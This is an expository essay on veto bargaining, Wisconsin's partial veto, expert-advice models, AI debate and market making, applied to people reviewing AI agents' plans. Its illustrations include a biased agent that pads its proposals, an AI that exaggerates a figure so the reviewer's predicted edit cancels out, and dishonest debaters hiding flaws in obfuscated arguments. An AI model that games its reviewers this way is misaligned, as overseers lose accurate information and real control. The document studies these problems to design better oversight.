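A reviewer can't win concessions by refusing repeatedly if the proposer knows what she wants. The political scientist David Primo proved in 2002 that the proposer then makes the same offer however many rounds there are, and she accepts it. In the last round she can do no better than the one-shot offer, so she gains nothing by rejecting that offer a round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every round before that. The result also holds when the rounds never end, as long as she isn't infinitely patient. The engineer with a fallback of −4 could reject every plan for a year and still face an offer of 4.

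This changes when the proposer is unsure what the reviewer wants, because it can learn from a refusal. In the earlier example, the strict reviewer wants 2.5 and the moderate one wants 6. If the proposer can make a second offer after a rejection, unless talks break down first, it can open with 10 and drop to 5 if the reviewer refuses. This works only if the moderate reviewer takes the 10 rather than waiting for the 5. Taking it leaves her 4 away from her favourite. Waiting leaves her 1 away if talks continue and 6 away if they break down, so she takes the 10 only if the chance of a breakdown is at least 0.6.

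Allowing a second offer can leave the reviewer worse off. Suppose the proposer thinks she is strict with probability 0.6. If it could make only one offer, it would make the safe offer of 5. If it can make a second offer, with a 0.6 chance that bargaining breaks down after a rejection, it opens with 10, and a moderate reviewer accepts.

If talks rarely break down, she does better by rejecting the 10, even though she prefers it to the fallback. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto. An AI agent can usually produce another plan within minutes, so talks are unlikely to break down, and a reviewer who approves every plan that beats the fallback is probably settling for too little.

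*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies what happens when the proposer can keep making offers indefinitely but cannot commit to future offers, and both sides are patient. Suppose the fallback is again 0 and the proposer wants 10, but the reviewer wants either 4 or 7. If she wants 4, she accepts anything up to 8.

In a "skimming" equilibrium, the proposer starts with a high offer and gradually lowers it to 8. A patient reviewer who wants 7 knows that the proposer will eventually offer 8 and refuses anything much worse, so the proposer does no better than if it had offered 8 at the start.

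"Leapfrogging" avoids this. The proposer opens with an offer just below 4. A reviewer who wants 4 accepts it. A reviewer who wants 7 rejects it, because it is slightly further from 7 than the 10 she will be offered next. The proposer then knows which reviewer it faces and offers 10 from that point on. It has no reason to come down to 8, because only the reviewer who wants 4 needed an offer that low, and she has already accepted. The reviewer who wants 7 accepts 10 because it is better for her than 0. The proposer gains from this method if the chance that the reviewer wants 7 is more than two in three. The reviewer who wants 7 ends up 3 away from her favourite, compared with 1 under skimming, while the reviewer who wants 4 gets what she wants.

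Ali and colleagues prove a general version for a range of possible favourites. They assume that the reviewer's loss is quadratic, that the proposer's utility is concave, and that the best one-shot menu would run from a minimum up to the proposer's favourite. If the players are patient enough, there is then an equilibrium in which the proposer does almost as well as if it could commit to a strategy in advance. Under further conditions there is also a skimming equilibrium, in which the reviewer gets roughly her favourite unless it is extreme. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur, and Ali and colleagues attribute the outcome to norms.

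Limiting the number of offers doesn't necessarily help the reviewer, because a proposer with few offers left can credibly refuse to make further concessions. Yudkowsky's limit of three tries for the Last Judge would keep her from steering the outcome, but it would also weaken her bargaining position against a proposer with its own agenda.

American presidents behave more as the uncertain-proposer models predict than as the original model does. They veto bills, and they sometimes say what would change their minds. Barack Obama, for example, returned a bill and promised to sign it once Congress had dealt with his concerns. Cameron and McCarty collect 18 predictions from these models, including that Congress makes concessions when it passes a vetoed bill again, and that important bills are more likely to be vetoed but win smaller concessions when Congress passes them again. They report that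 many predictions of this kind have systematic support across several institutions. This evidence comes from bargaining between people, however, and an AI proposer may not bargain the way Congress does.

### How a right to delete becomes a right to write

Many constitutions grant a right to reject parts of a bill, a power between the plain veto and free editing. Champagne, Duros and Kasper (2019), in *The Wisconsin Governor's Partial Veto*, count 44 American states whose governors have some form of item veto, which usually lets them strike out or reduce individual sums in a spending bill.

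The case for letting a governor veto single items is that legislatures bundle many items into one bill. In 1913 Wisconsin's legislature voted to spend nearly $25 million, about four-fifths of it in "blanket bills". Governor Francis McGovern complained that such bills carried 50 to 100 items and arrived too late for anyone to judge them, which left him little choice but to approve them whole. He wanted either an item veto or a separate bill for each item.

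An amendatory veto goes further and lets the executive return a bill with changes written in. Several Latin American presidents have this power, including those of Chile and Uruguay. Champagne and colleagues describe a Wisconsin version that the state senate considered and rejected in 1925. Under that proposal, a bill would have become law with the governor's amendments if a simple majority in each house accepted them.

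On the first line of outcomes, the legislature was the proposer at 10 and the governor was the reviewer at 0. If we ignore overrides, an amendatory veto lets the governor propose a change that the legislature then accepts or rejects. With a fallback of −4, the governor sends back a bill at 0, and the legislature accepts it because 0 is closer to 10 than −4 is. The governor gets everything an edit right would bring. With a fallback of 4, the legislature prefers the fallback to a bill at 0, so it rejects the amendment and the outcome stays at 4, as it would under a plain veto. An amendatory veto is therefore as good as an edit right only when both sides want to move away from the fallback in the same direction.

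Since 1930 Wisconsin's constitution has let the governor approve a spending bill "in whole or in part". Governors hardly used the partial veto until 1969, when Warren Knowles made 27 in one budget. Tommy Thompson made 457 in the 1991 budget. "Part" had come to include single letters, which governors struck so that the remaining ones formed new words, until voters banned the practice in 1990. In 2008 voters also banned joining parts of different sentences to make a new one.

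Wisconsin's limits on the governor's partial veto did not stop him from deleting digits. In 2023 Governor Tony Evers asked the legislature to let school districts raise more revenue, by $350 per pupil in one year, $650 in the next and then in line with inflation. The legislature allowed $325 in each of two school years, 2023–24 and 2024–25, and dropped the link to inflation. Evers deleted words, digits and a hyphen so that the dates read 2023–2425. This extended the two-year provision to 402 years and gave him an open-ended increase much like the one the legislature had refused.

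In *LeMieux v. Evers* (2025), four of the Wisconsin Supreme Court's seven justices upheld the deletions. The court requires the remaining text to be a "complete, entire, and workable law" on the same subject as the original, but it doesn't require the policy to stay the same. It describes the governor's power as "quasi-legislative". According to the State Democracy Research Initiative, a group at the University of Wisconsin Law School, the power was meant to restrain spending and the trading of favours between legislators, and no other state interprets a similar clause so broadly.

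The smaller the pieces a reviewer can delete, the more she can change what a plan says. If she can strike single words, she can turn one twenty-word step into more than a million versions, far more than she gets by striking whole steps from a ten-step plan. Most of these versions are gibberish, but a few may reverse the original meaning, as happens when she deletes "not" from "do not erase the old database before June." An interface that lets people delete freely but not add anything therefore gives them more power to steer, and more ways to make a mistake, than its designer may have intended.

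Wisconsin has responded by banning one use of the partial veto at a time. In November 2026, 51% of voters approved a ban on using it to create new taxes or fees (Redman, 2026, *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*). The ban covers what critics called Evers's "400-year tax", but it might not have stopped Scott Walker, an earlier governor who turned a one-year moratorium on certain school referendum requests into a 1,000-year one.

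Legislators can also draft bills to avoid the partial veto. It applies only to bills that spend money, and *Developments in the Governor's Partial Veto Authority* (McCarthy, 2025) describes a unanimous ruling that a bill appropriating $0 doesn't qualify. The legislature can now create a programme in one bill and fund it in another, so the governor can only accept or reject the text of the programme as a whole.

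## Models of expert advice: when giving up the right to amend brings better information

The bargaining models assume that the reviewer knows how each plan would turn out for her. But people usually ask an AI system for a plan because it has information they lack, and how much of that information they get depends on whether they can edit the plan or only accept or reject it. A system that expects the reviewer to edit its plan may write a less informative one.

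### Why an adviser who expects edits speaks vaguely

Suppose the engineer's agent also recommends how large the new server should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right size, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The agent knows ω from load tests, but the engineer doesn't. She wants a server of size ω, while the agent wants ω + 0.1, perhaps because its developer trained it to avoid slow responses and never penalised it for the rent. The 0.1 is the agent's bias, b. The engineer's loss is the square of the gap between the size chosen and ω.

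With no advice she picks the middle, 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833.

Now suppose the agent advises the engineer, who can then set any size she likes. Economists call this cheap talk, because the agent can send any message without penalty, and the message binds nobody and can't be checked. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such messages can carry. If the right size is 0.4 and the engineer takes the agent at its word, it will say 0.5. If she learns to subtract 0.1, it will say 0.6, and if she then subtracts 0.2, it will say 0.7. She can't trust any exact number, because the agent gains by inflating any number she would believe.

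A vague statement can be honest, though. Let the agent say only "small" (ω is below some line a) or "large" (ω is above it). She responds with the middle of the range she has been told, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. The agent will be honest on both sides of the line only if it is indifferent when ω is exactly a, so its favourite size at that point has to lie midway between her two responses:

a + 0.1 = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = 0.3.

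She therefore picks 0.15 when she hears "small" and 0.65 when she hears "large". A range of length L adds L³/12 to her average loss, so the total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.0308. The advice cuts her loss by nearly two thirds, but she still doesn't learn most of what the agent knows.

"Large" covers more than twice as much of the scale as "small" because the agent is tempted to overuse it. A third word wouldn't help, because honest advice in N categories requires 2N(N − 1)b to be less than 1, where b is the bias. Three categories therefore need a bias below 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 or more, honest advice is impossible even with two categories, and she learns nothing.

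### The case for forbidding amendments

Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, used this theory to explain why the US House of Representatives restricted its own power to amend bills. A majority of the House can set its own rules, yet from the late nineteenth century it often adopted "special orders" that limited or banned amendments to a committee's bill. They argued that a committee has more reason to put what it knows into a bill if the House can't rewrite it.

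Suppose the engineer is bound by a closed rule with a fallback of 0.5, which is what she would choose without advice. In the equilibrium that Gilligan and Krehbiel describe, the result depends on the right size:

- If it is below 0.4 or above 0.8, the agent proposes exactly the size it wants and she accepts. She can work out ω by subtracting 0.1, but she can't act on it.
- If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, she ends up with the fallback.
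- If it is between 0.6 and 0.8, the agent always proposes 0.9, and she accepts.

The jump to 0.9 keeps the agent from bluffing. Suppose the right size was 0.62 and the agent proposed its true favourite, 0.72. She would accept, since the fallback of 0.5 is further from 0.62. But an agent that knew the right size was 0.55 would also ask for 0.72 to avoid the fallback, so she would learn to distrust such requests. The request has to be as large as 0.9 because, when the right size is just under 0.6, the agent wants almost 0.7 and would bluff if a request much below 0.9 could save it from the fallback.

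Her average loss is 0.0153, about half the 0.0308 she loses when she can amend freely. Gilligan and Krehbiel divide such losses into an informational part, from not knowing the facts, and a distributional part, from outcomes that favor the proposer. Here 0.0053 of the loss is informational and 0.0100 is distributional. When she can amend freely, the whole loss is informational, and the outcome is on average the one she wants.

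The closed rule also gives the expert more reason to gather information. Suppose the agent has to pay for the load tests and shares the engineer's dislike of uncertainty. If she can amend freely, the agent gains 0.0525 from running them, because the outcome becomes less uncertain. Under the closed rule it gains 0.0880, because the outcome also moves towards the one it prefers. If the tests cost 0.07, the agent runs them only under the closed rule, and an engineer who insists on her right to amend is back to a loss of 0.0833. It isn't obvious that this applies to AI systems. Some decide how much checking to do before they answer, but a developer can also require the tests.

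In this example, the closed rule stops being better for the engineer once the bias exceeds about 0.157. Gilligan and Krehbiel likewise find that a majority should keep the right to amend when a committee's aims are very far from its own. At intermediate distances, they find that whether it should do so depends on the cost of expertise.

### Handing over the decision, with a cap

The engineer could go further and let the agent choose the size, with no veto. The agent always picks ω + 0.1, so she always loses 0.1², or 0.0100. That is a third of her loss with free amendment and lower than her loss under the closed rule.

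She can do a little better by delegating the choice with a cap, c. The agent picks ω + b until it reaches the cap and then picks c. Her average loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

As the cap c rises, her average loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², so the best cap is 1 − b, or 0.9. When the right size is below 0.8, she loses 0.01. When it is between 0.8 and 1, she gets 0.9, which is the size she would choose if she knew only that the right size was in that range. Her average loss is 0.0087.

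| Agent's bias | Advice she can amend | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

Giving up the right to amend helps the decision-maker most when the agent nearly shares her aims. It cuts her loss by more than four fifths when the agent's bias is 0.05. When the bias is 0.3, full delegation is worse for her than taking no advice, though the cap still helps.

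These figures measure accuracy rather than control. Under delegation, every server below the cap is too large by the same amount, and the agent has chosen the direction of the error. If the engineer orders hundreds of servers and cares mainly about the total rent, she may prefer advice she can amend, because the errors it leads to cancel out over time and the agent's padding does not.

#### A veto that works as a cap

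Mylovanov (2008) proves in *Veto-based delegation* that a reviewer who can choose the fallback needs only a veto to get the best available result. In the server example, she sets the fallback at 0.9, so if she rejects the proposal, the hosting company supplies a server of that size.

If the agent proposes 0.5, she infers that the right size is 0.4. The proposal is 0.1 too large, but the fallback of 0.9 would be 0.5 too large, so she accepts. If the agent proposes 0.95, she infers that the right size is about 0.85, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.95, so she rejects. The agent knows this and never proposes more than 0.9. The outcome and her loss of 0.0087 are the same as with the cap.

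A bad fallback weakened the reviewer in the bargaining models, but here it is useful because it keeps her from rejecting modest proposals merely to correct the agent's padding. The fallback should become more extreme as the agent becomes more trustworthy. At a bias of 0.01, it should be 0.99.

The arrangement is fragile if the engineer makes mistakes. If she carelessly rejects a proposal when she needs a server of 0.2, she ends up with one of 0.9. If she rejects proposals at random, each rejection makes her worse off by about 0.235 on average, while the veto makes her better off by only 0.0013 per decision compared with full delegation. One careless rejection in about 175 proposals is enough to cancel the benefit. A software limit that blocks any request above 0.9 would be safer, because she would have nothing to reject by accident.

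Mylovanov's result covers an agent that is always biased in the same direction, and one that exaggerates at both ends, asking for too little when the right answer is low and too much when it is high. The working-paper version gives an example of an agent with the opposite habit, which pulls its proposals towards the middle. A veto can't reproduce every delegation rule for such an agent. This does no harm in the example, where the best policy is to let the agent decide. A fallback of 0.5 achieves that, because the reviewer always prefers the agent's proposal to the fallback.

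### Whether to keep a veto at all

Reviewers often can't choose the fallback. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) finds that when the fallback is fixed, keeping a veto usually leaves the principal (the party who delegates) worse off than delegating without one, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The engineer also does worse with a veto when the fallback is 0.5. She loses 0.0153 if she keeps it and 0.0100 if she gives it up, because the threat of rejection makes the agent less candid about sizes between 0.4 and 0.8.

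As Mylovanov restates the condition, full delegation is better than the veto whenever the bias is at most (1 − fallback)/3. If the bias is 0.1, full delegation is better when the fallback is at most 0.7. When the fallback is above 0.7, a reviewer who is not too averse to risk does better with the veto.

*Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) reaches the opposite conclusion. However far apart the two parties' aims are, a veto beats delegation if low-quality projects are likely enough and the veto induces the agent to drop those it would otherwise carry out. Suppose 40% of the plans an unsupervised agent would carry out lose the engineer 10 each, and the rest gain her 5 each. Under full delegation, she loses an average of 1 per plan. If having a veto makes the agent drop the bad plans, she gains an average of 3 per original plan.

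The two results are compatible because they concern different risks. Dessein's agent always picks a number that is somewhat too high, as with the choice of a server's size, and the main risk is that the principal will lose the agent's information. Marino's agent has some projects that should never go ahead, like the proposal to erase a database. Mylovanov attributes the disagreement to the fallback, which neither model lets the principal design.

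Some decisions are a yes or a no, as when an agent asks to run a single command. *Accept or Reject*, a paper on how organisations approve projects, finds that in such cases an uninformed principal who listens to advice gets the same outcome as one who delegates. Suppose a command's value to the engineer is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and the agent recommends every command worth more than −0.2 because those are the ones it wants to run. A recommended command is worth 0.4 on average, so she approves every one, including those that do slight harm. Her right to refuse makes no difference unless she has her own information about the command.

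### Two advisers who pull in opposite directions

All these results assume one expert. Krishna and Morgan's *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001) finds that when a committee's members have opposed biases, a legislature can learn everything they know and act on it under the open rule, while the closed rule always wastes some information. With a single expert, or several who lean the same way, the closed rule conveys more. They also find that this gain outweighs the distributional loss however far the experts' aims are from the legislature's, whereas Gilligan and Krehbiel had recommended the open rule for extreme committees.

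Advisers with opposed biases can keep each other honest. Suppose one agent wants servers 0.1 too large and another wants them 0.1 too small. Both know the right size and report it separately. If they agree, the engineer uses their number. If the first reports 0.5 and the second 0.4, she can't tell whether the first overstated a true 0.4 or the second understated a true 0.5. She can deter both lies by ordering a server of 0.7 whenever this happens. When the truth is 0.4, the first agent wants 0.5, so it prefers the honest 0.4 to 0.7. When the truth is 0.5, the second agent wants 0.4, which is even further from 0.7. Neither gains by lying, so both tell the truth and she gets the right size.

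The weak point is her response to disagreement. She would order 0.7 willingly only if she believed, after hearing 0.4 and 0.5, that the right size was about 0.7, and few people would. Krehbiel's reply that same year, *Plausibility of Signals by a Heterogeneous Committee*, questioned whether the equilibrium plausibly described how legislators behave. The scheme also fails if the two agents collude or if they make honest mistakes, which would regularly trigger the punishment. AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, relies on similarly opposed interests.

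### Refusing at random

Some advisers want the same thing whatever the facts are. A financial adviser paid by commission may recommend the most expensive product to every client. If the engineer's agent always favored the largest server, she would learn nothing about what she needs from its plain advice or from its choice within a range of sizes.

*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) shows that a reviewer can still get information from such an adviser by using a veto at random. In the paper's example, a policy maker can choose a mild policy, an aggressive policy or the status quo. The facts are equally likely to favour the mild policy or the aggressive one, and only the adviser knows which.

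| Outcome | Policy maker's payoff if it suits the facts | Policy maker's payoff if it doesn't | Adviser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild policy | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Aggressive policy | 1 | −3 | 2 |

The policy maker announces that she will approve any proposal for the mild policy but will toss a coin to decide on any proposal for the aggressive one. The adviser then gets 1 from proposing the mild policy and an average of ½ × 2 = 1 from proposing the aggressive one. The adviser gains nothing by lying, so may as well propose whichever policy suits the facts. Half the time the policy maker gets a suitable mild policy, worth 1, and half the time she gets a coin toss between a suitable aggressive policy and the status quo, worth ½ on average. Her average payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. Hu and Lei report that no other scheme that keeps the adviser honest does better.

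Under this scheme, she has to reject the aggressive policy half the time when an honest adviser proposes it, even though she knows it is right. If she approved it every time, the adviser would always propose it, and she would do better to ignore the advice and keep the status quo. Without a binding promise, the most she can average is ⅓. The adviser then also proposes the aggressive policy in a third of the cases that call for the mild one, which is just often enough to leave her indifferent between approving and rejecting.

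Hu and Lei prove more generally that the best scheme takes this form, randomizing only between the proposal and the status quo, if the reviewer is more risk-averse than the adviser over the options other than the status quo. They give a counterexample in which that condition fails and the reviewer does almost perfectly without ever using the veto. Software could keep this kind of promise more easily than a person could, by automatically refusing a fixed share of requests for, say, administrator rights, but it would have to refuse some that everyone involved could see were justified.

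### The promise not to edit

The engineer in the server example has the same problem as the policy maker, though it is less visible. When the agent proposes 0.5 and she infers that the right size is 0.4, she will change the proposal to 0.4 if the interface lets her. The agent will then start padding its numbers, she will discount them, and they will be back to communicating only "small" or "large". Having the right to edit hurts her even if she intends not to use it, because the agent has no reason to believe she won't.

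A little extra discretion does the same damage. Suppose she can choose between a server of size 0.9 and one of size 0.5 after rejecting a proposal. She would override any proposal between 0.5 and 0.7, since 0.5 is closer to what she needs, so the agent would stop being candid in that range. Mylovanov proves that, for the best result, her options after a rejection can include only one of the sizes the agent is meant to choose from, the largest.

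Legislatures face the same problem, because a majority that adopts a closed rule could vote to drop it after reading the bill. Gilligan and Krehbiel point out that the House makes its commitments more credible by giving procedural powers to others, such as the Speaker and the Rules Committee. In their model, the majority commits before the committee writes the bill, whereas in Banks's model of restrictive rules it decides after seeing the bill.

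An interface without an edit button could serve the same purpose, but only if the reviewer can't amend the plan some other way. If the engineer can write "same plan, size 0.4" in a comment box beside the reject button, and the agent revises its plan in response, the engineer has in effect amended it. In the models, the reviewer gives up her own right to amend because she expects to gain, but in practice the developer often makes that decision, and the developer may be the source of the bias.

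An agent that shares the reviewer's aims exactly has no reason to pad its proposals, so it loses nothing when she edits them. The same goes for an agent whose claims she can check. If she can rerun the load tests in a minute, she can learn the results without giving up the right to edit. The informational case for the closed rule is therefore strongest when the agent's aims are close to hers but not identical, she can't verify what it knows, and it adjusts its proposals to how she treats them.

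### Editing with poor knowledge

So far the engineer has known nothing of her own about the right size. Most reviewers know something, and whether their edits help depends on how much. The following is an illustration with invented numbers. An AI estimates a quantity with a mean squared error of 1. The reviewer's own estimate has a mean squared error of 9, so she is typically three times as far off. Neither errs systematically in one direction, and their errors are independent. If she moves the AI's figure a fraction w of the way towards her own, the result has a mean squared error of

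(1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 9 = 1 − 2w + 10w².

This is below 1 only if w is less than 0.2. Moving 10% of the way toward her own figure is best, and reduces the error only to 0.9. Splitting the difference raises it to 2.5, and substituting her own figure raises it to 9. So the reviewer can gain at most 0.1 by editing, and she can easily lose fifteen times as much by splitting the difference, which feels like a modest compromise.

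The result is worse if the two estimates share errors, as they will if she looked at the AI's figure before forming her own. With a correlation of one third between the errors, the mean squared error after her edit is 1 + 8w², so any edit increases the error. A reviewer who records her own estimate before seeing the AI's figure keeps it more independent, which makes her edits more useful and less anchored.

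*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) studies people who have useful private knowledge but are also biased. In the model, either an algorithm's designer or a human agent who knows more about the case makes the final decision. Letting the human decide is worthwhile only if the designer would make the same decision after seeing what the human knows.

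Suppose a child-protection agency wants to investigate any report with a risk above 30%, while an overworked social worker investigates only above 50%. If the worker's knowledge of a family can move the estimate to 10% or 70%, the agency and the worker agree in both cases, and the worker should decide. If it can move the estimate only to 20% or 40%, the worker will never investigate, even in the 40% cases that the agency would have investigated. Xu concludes that requiring a human in the loop can make some decisions worse than they would be with no human.

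#### Exaggerating to cancel an edit

An AI that can predict how a reviewer will edit its proposal can adjust the proposal to cancel out the edit. Suppose it estimates that a job needs 100 gigabytes of storage, and predicts that the reviewer will think 60 is enough and move its figure 20% of the way towards hers. It proposes 110. She lowers that to 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 60 = 100, which is the AI's original estimate, and believes she has exercised some control.

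The same thing happens if the engineer always subtracts 0.1 from the proposed size of a server. The agent adds 0.2 to the right size instead of 0.1, so the server is still 0.1 too large. Her loss is 0.0100, the same as under full delegation. That is better than the 0.0308 she would lose by adjusting her discount each time, because with a fixed discount she can still work out the right size from the agent's number. But her edits don't improve on full delegation, and they add a risk. If she is away and a colleague approves the padded number unedited, the server is 0.2 too large and the loss is 0.0400.

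### Evidence from Congress and the laboratory

The theory predicts that legislatures will give up the right to amend mainly when the proposer shares their aims. Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation*, tested this on bills in the US House from January 2001 to January 2011. They measured a sponsor's bias as the distance between the voting records of the sponsor and the majority leader, who stood in for the House as a whole. The estimated probability of a closed rule was close to 1 for sponsors with almost no bias and close to 0 for sponsors with a very large bias.

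In between, both rules were common, and Ambrus and colleagues conclude that considerations other than information also matter. The pattern could have a simpler explanation. They classify sponsors who vote like the majority leader as "unbiased," so a party leadership that just wanted to protect its allies' bills from amendment would produce much the same pattern.

A laboratory experiment can separate these explanations because the experimenters assign the biases and the rules. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2019), by Marco Battaglini, Ernest Lai, Wooyoung Lim and Joseph Tao-yi Wang, tests Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1989 sequel, in which two committee members have opposing biases. Participants played either the committee members, who knew the facts, or the legislature, which didn't. Under the open rule, the legislature could choose any policy after hearing from both members.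 Under the closed rule, it could choose only between one member's proposal and a status quo. The experimenters also varied how extreme the biases were.

The committee members conveyed useful information despite their biases, which helped legislatures make better decisions. They conveyed less when their biases were more extreme, so the opposed advisers fell short of the full honesty that Krishna and Morgan had shown to be possible. The open rule was also better than the closed rule at keeping outcomes from leaning towards one member, and when the biases were milder, this advantage outweighed any informational benefit of the closed rule.

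The last finding conflicts with the server example, where a milder bias strengthens the case for giving up amendments. Part of the reason may be that the engineer had one adviser and these legislatures had two, so a legislature that kept its right to amend could compare their accounts. The advisers may also have been more candid than the theory assumes, since people in cheap-talk experiments often tell more of the truth than their incentives require. With more candid advisers, a legislature loses less information by keeping the right to amend.

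## Debate and market making: designs in which the human only judges

The legislature in Krishna and Morgan's model hears two opposed experts and can then choose any policy. In AI debate, a human also hears two opposed advisers, but only names the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge without help.

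### How a debate works

1. Two AI agents, which may be copies of one model, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human reads the exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as to pick the agent "who said the most useful true thing".
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Once neither agent has anything useful to add, the judge only has to compare the two places. She doesn't have to think of a destination herself or know anything about passport services. If Alice opens with a poor destination, Bob can win by naming a better one,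 so with perfect play Alice has to open with the best.

Competition of this kind can get a judge the same result as a right to edit. In the bargaining models, a lone proposer facing a fallback of −4 offered 4. Two proposers that cared only about winning would keep moving closer to the reviewer's favourite until one offered 0, which is what she would have written herself. In the database example, a rival agent could win by offering the same plan with a month's grace, and the engineer would get the plan worth 10 without having thought of the change. This works only if the rival puts winning ahead of getting rid of the old database. If the same developer trained both agents to save on storage, both might leave out the month's grace.

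Thousands of verdicts together steer what an agent learns, much as unlimited refusals would let the Last Judge steer a superintelligence. Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict human verdicts, because human time is limited. After training, an agent can state its answer without a debate or a judge. An engineer who receives a plan from such an agent still needs her own right to veto or edit it.

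### Why judging can take less knowledge than writing

Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one agent defends the migration plan and the other objects that the command for step three skips the table of refunds. The first agent replies that this table is empty. The engineer can settle the dispute by opening the table. She doesn't need to read the other commands or know how to write any command in the plan.

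Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they take. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that has time only for short calculations (formally, it runs in polynomial time, so its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length). Working alone, this algorithm can solve the problems in a class called P. If one AI gives it an answer with evidence it can check, it can solve the problems in the class NP. If two AIs debate and both play perfectly, it can solve the problems in PSPACE. A computer can solve these with a modest amount of memory but may need an enormous amount of time, as when finding the best move in a long board game.

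Counting primes shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. To defend her total, she has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. After ten halvings they reach a single number, say 1,001, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge finds that 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, so Bob wins. The judge has checked ten sums and one number instead of a thousand numbers.

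The theorem assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power and that the judge gets the last small question right. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment that used images instead of language. Two agents disagreed about which handwritten digit an image showed, and each revealed pixels to a weak classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them, whereas a debater using words can make false claims.

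The subject of the debate also matters. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models the human as approving one of two answers. The paper points out that the most convincing answer is sure to be the most accurate when the winner is easy to establish, as with the solution to a set of equations. It is much harder to establish which of two immigration policies is better.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

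Bob could beat Alice's count because he could tell which half of the range contained the error. Suppose instead that the question is whether a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and that the number is secretly the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but Alice claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows one of these claims is false, but to say which, he would have to find the factors, which is infeasible.

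In debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. To build such an argument, the debater picks a sub-claim that supports the answer and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After ten rounds, the argument rests on around five plausible false claims, and the debater doesn't know which they are.

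Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them flawed, and the judge has time to check five. She finds nothing wrong 95% of the time, and in those cases the argument looks just as good as an honest one of the same length. With either argument, one debater says it is sound and the other says it probably contains a mistake somewhere. She can't always ask to see the whole argument in a form she could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this version can be far too long for the AI to write out, even if the AI's own reasoning was short.

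The main reply is *prover-estimator debate*, which changes Bob's job. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question small enough for the human to answer. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob was, provided she named the direction correctly.

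Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither agent knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that sub-claim into ten in the same way, his estimate is off by about 0.01. She gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can match any dishonest prover on average without needing much more computing power than she has.

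An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug show it works. If two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because an error in any step can change the conclusion. With d levels of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where the last round is worth up to 1. With two levels, that is 1/64 for the drug claim and 1/1,000 for the chain.

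The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments because they are delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, which is right only if whatever happens after a rejection is harmless. The result is still purely theoretical. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects by redefining stability.

### Predicting what a person will finally believe

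In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a different design in *AI safety via market making*. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a human will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the trader, supplies the argument that will move the forecast most. The name comes from financial markets, where a market maker quotes a price and traders profit when they know something that will change it.

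Suppose the question is whether the migration plan will lose any data, and the forecast is the probability the engineer will finally assign to "yes". The figures in this example are invented.

| Round | Forecast | The trader's argument | New forecast | Trader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Orders keep arriving while step three copies the tables. | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Step six copies those orders after the shop pauses. | 0.05 | 0.85 |
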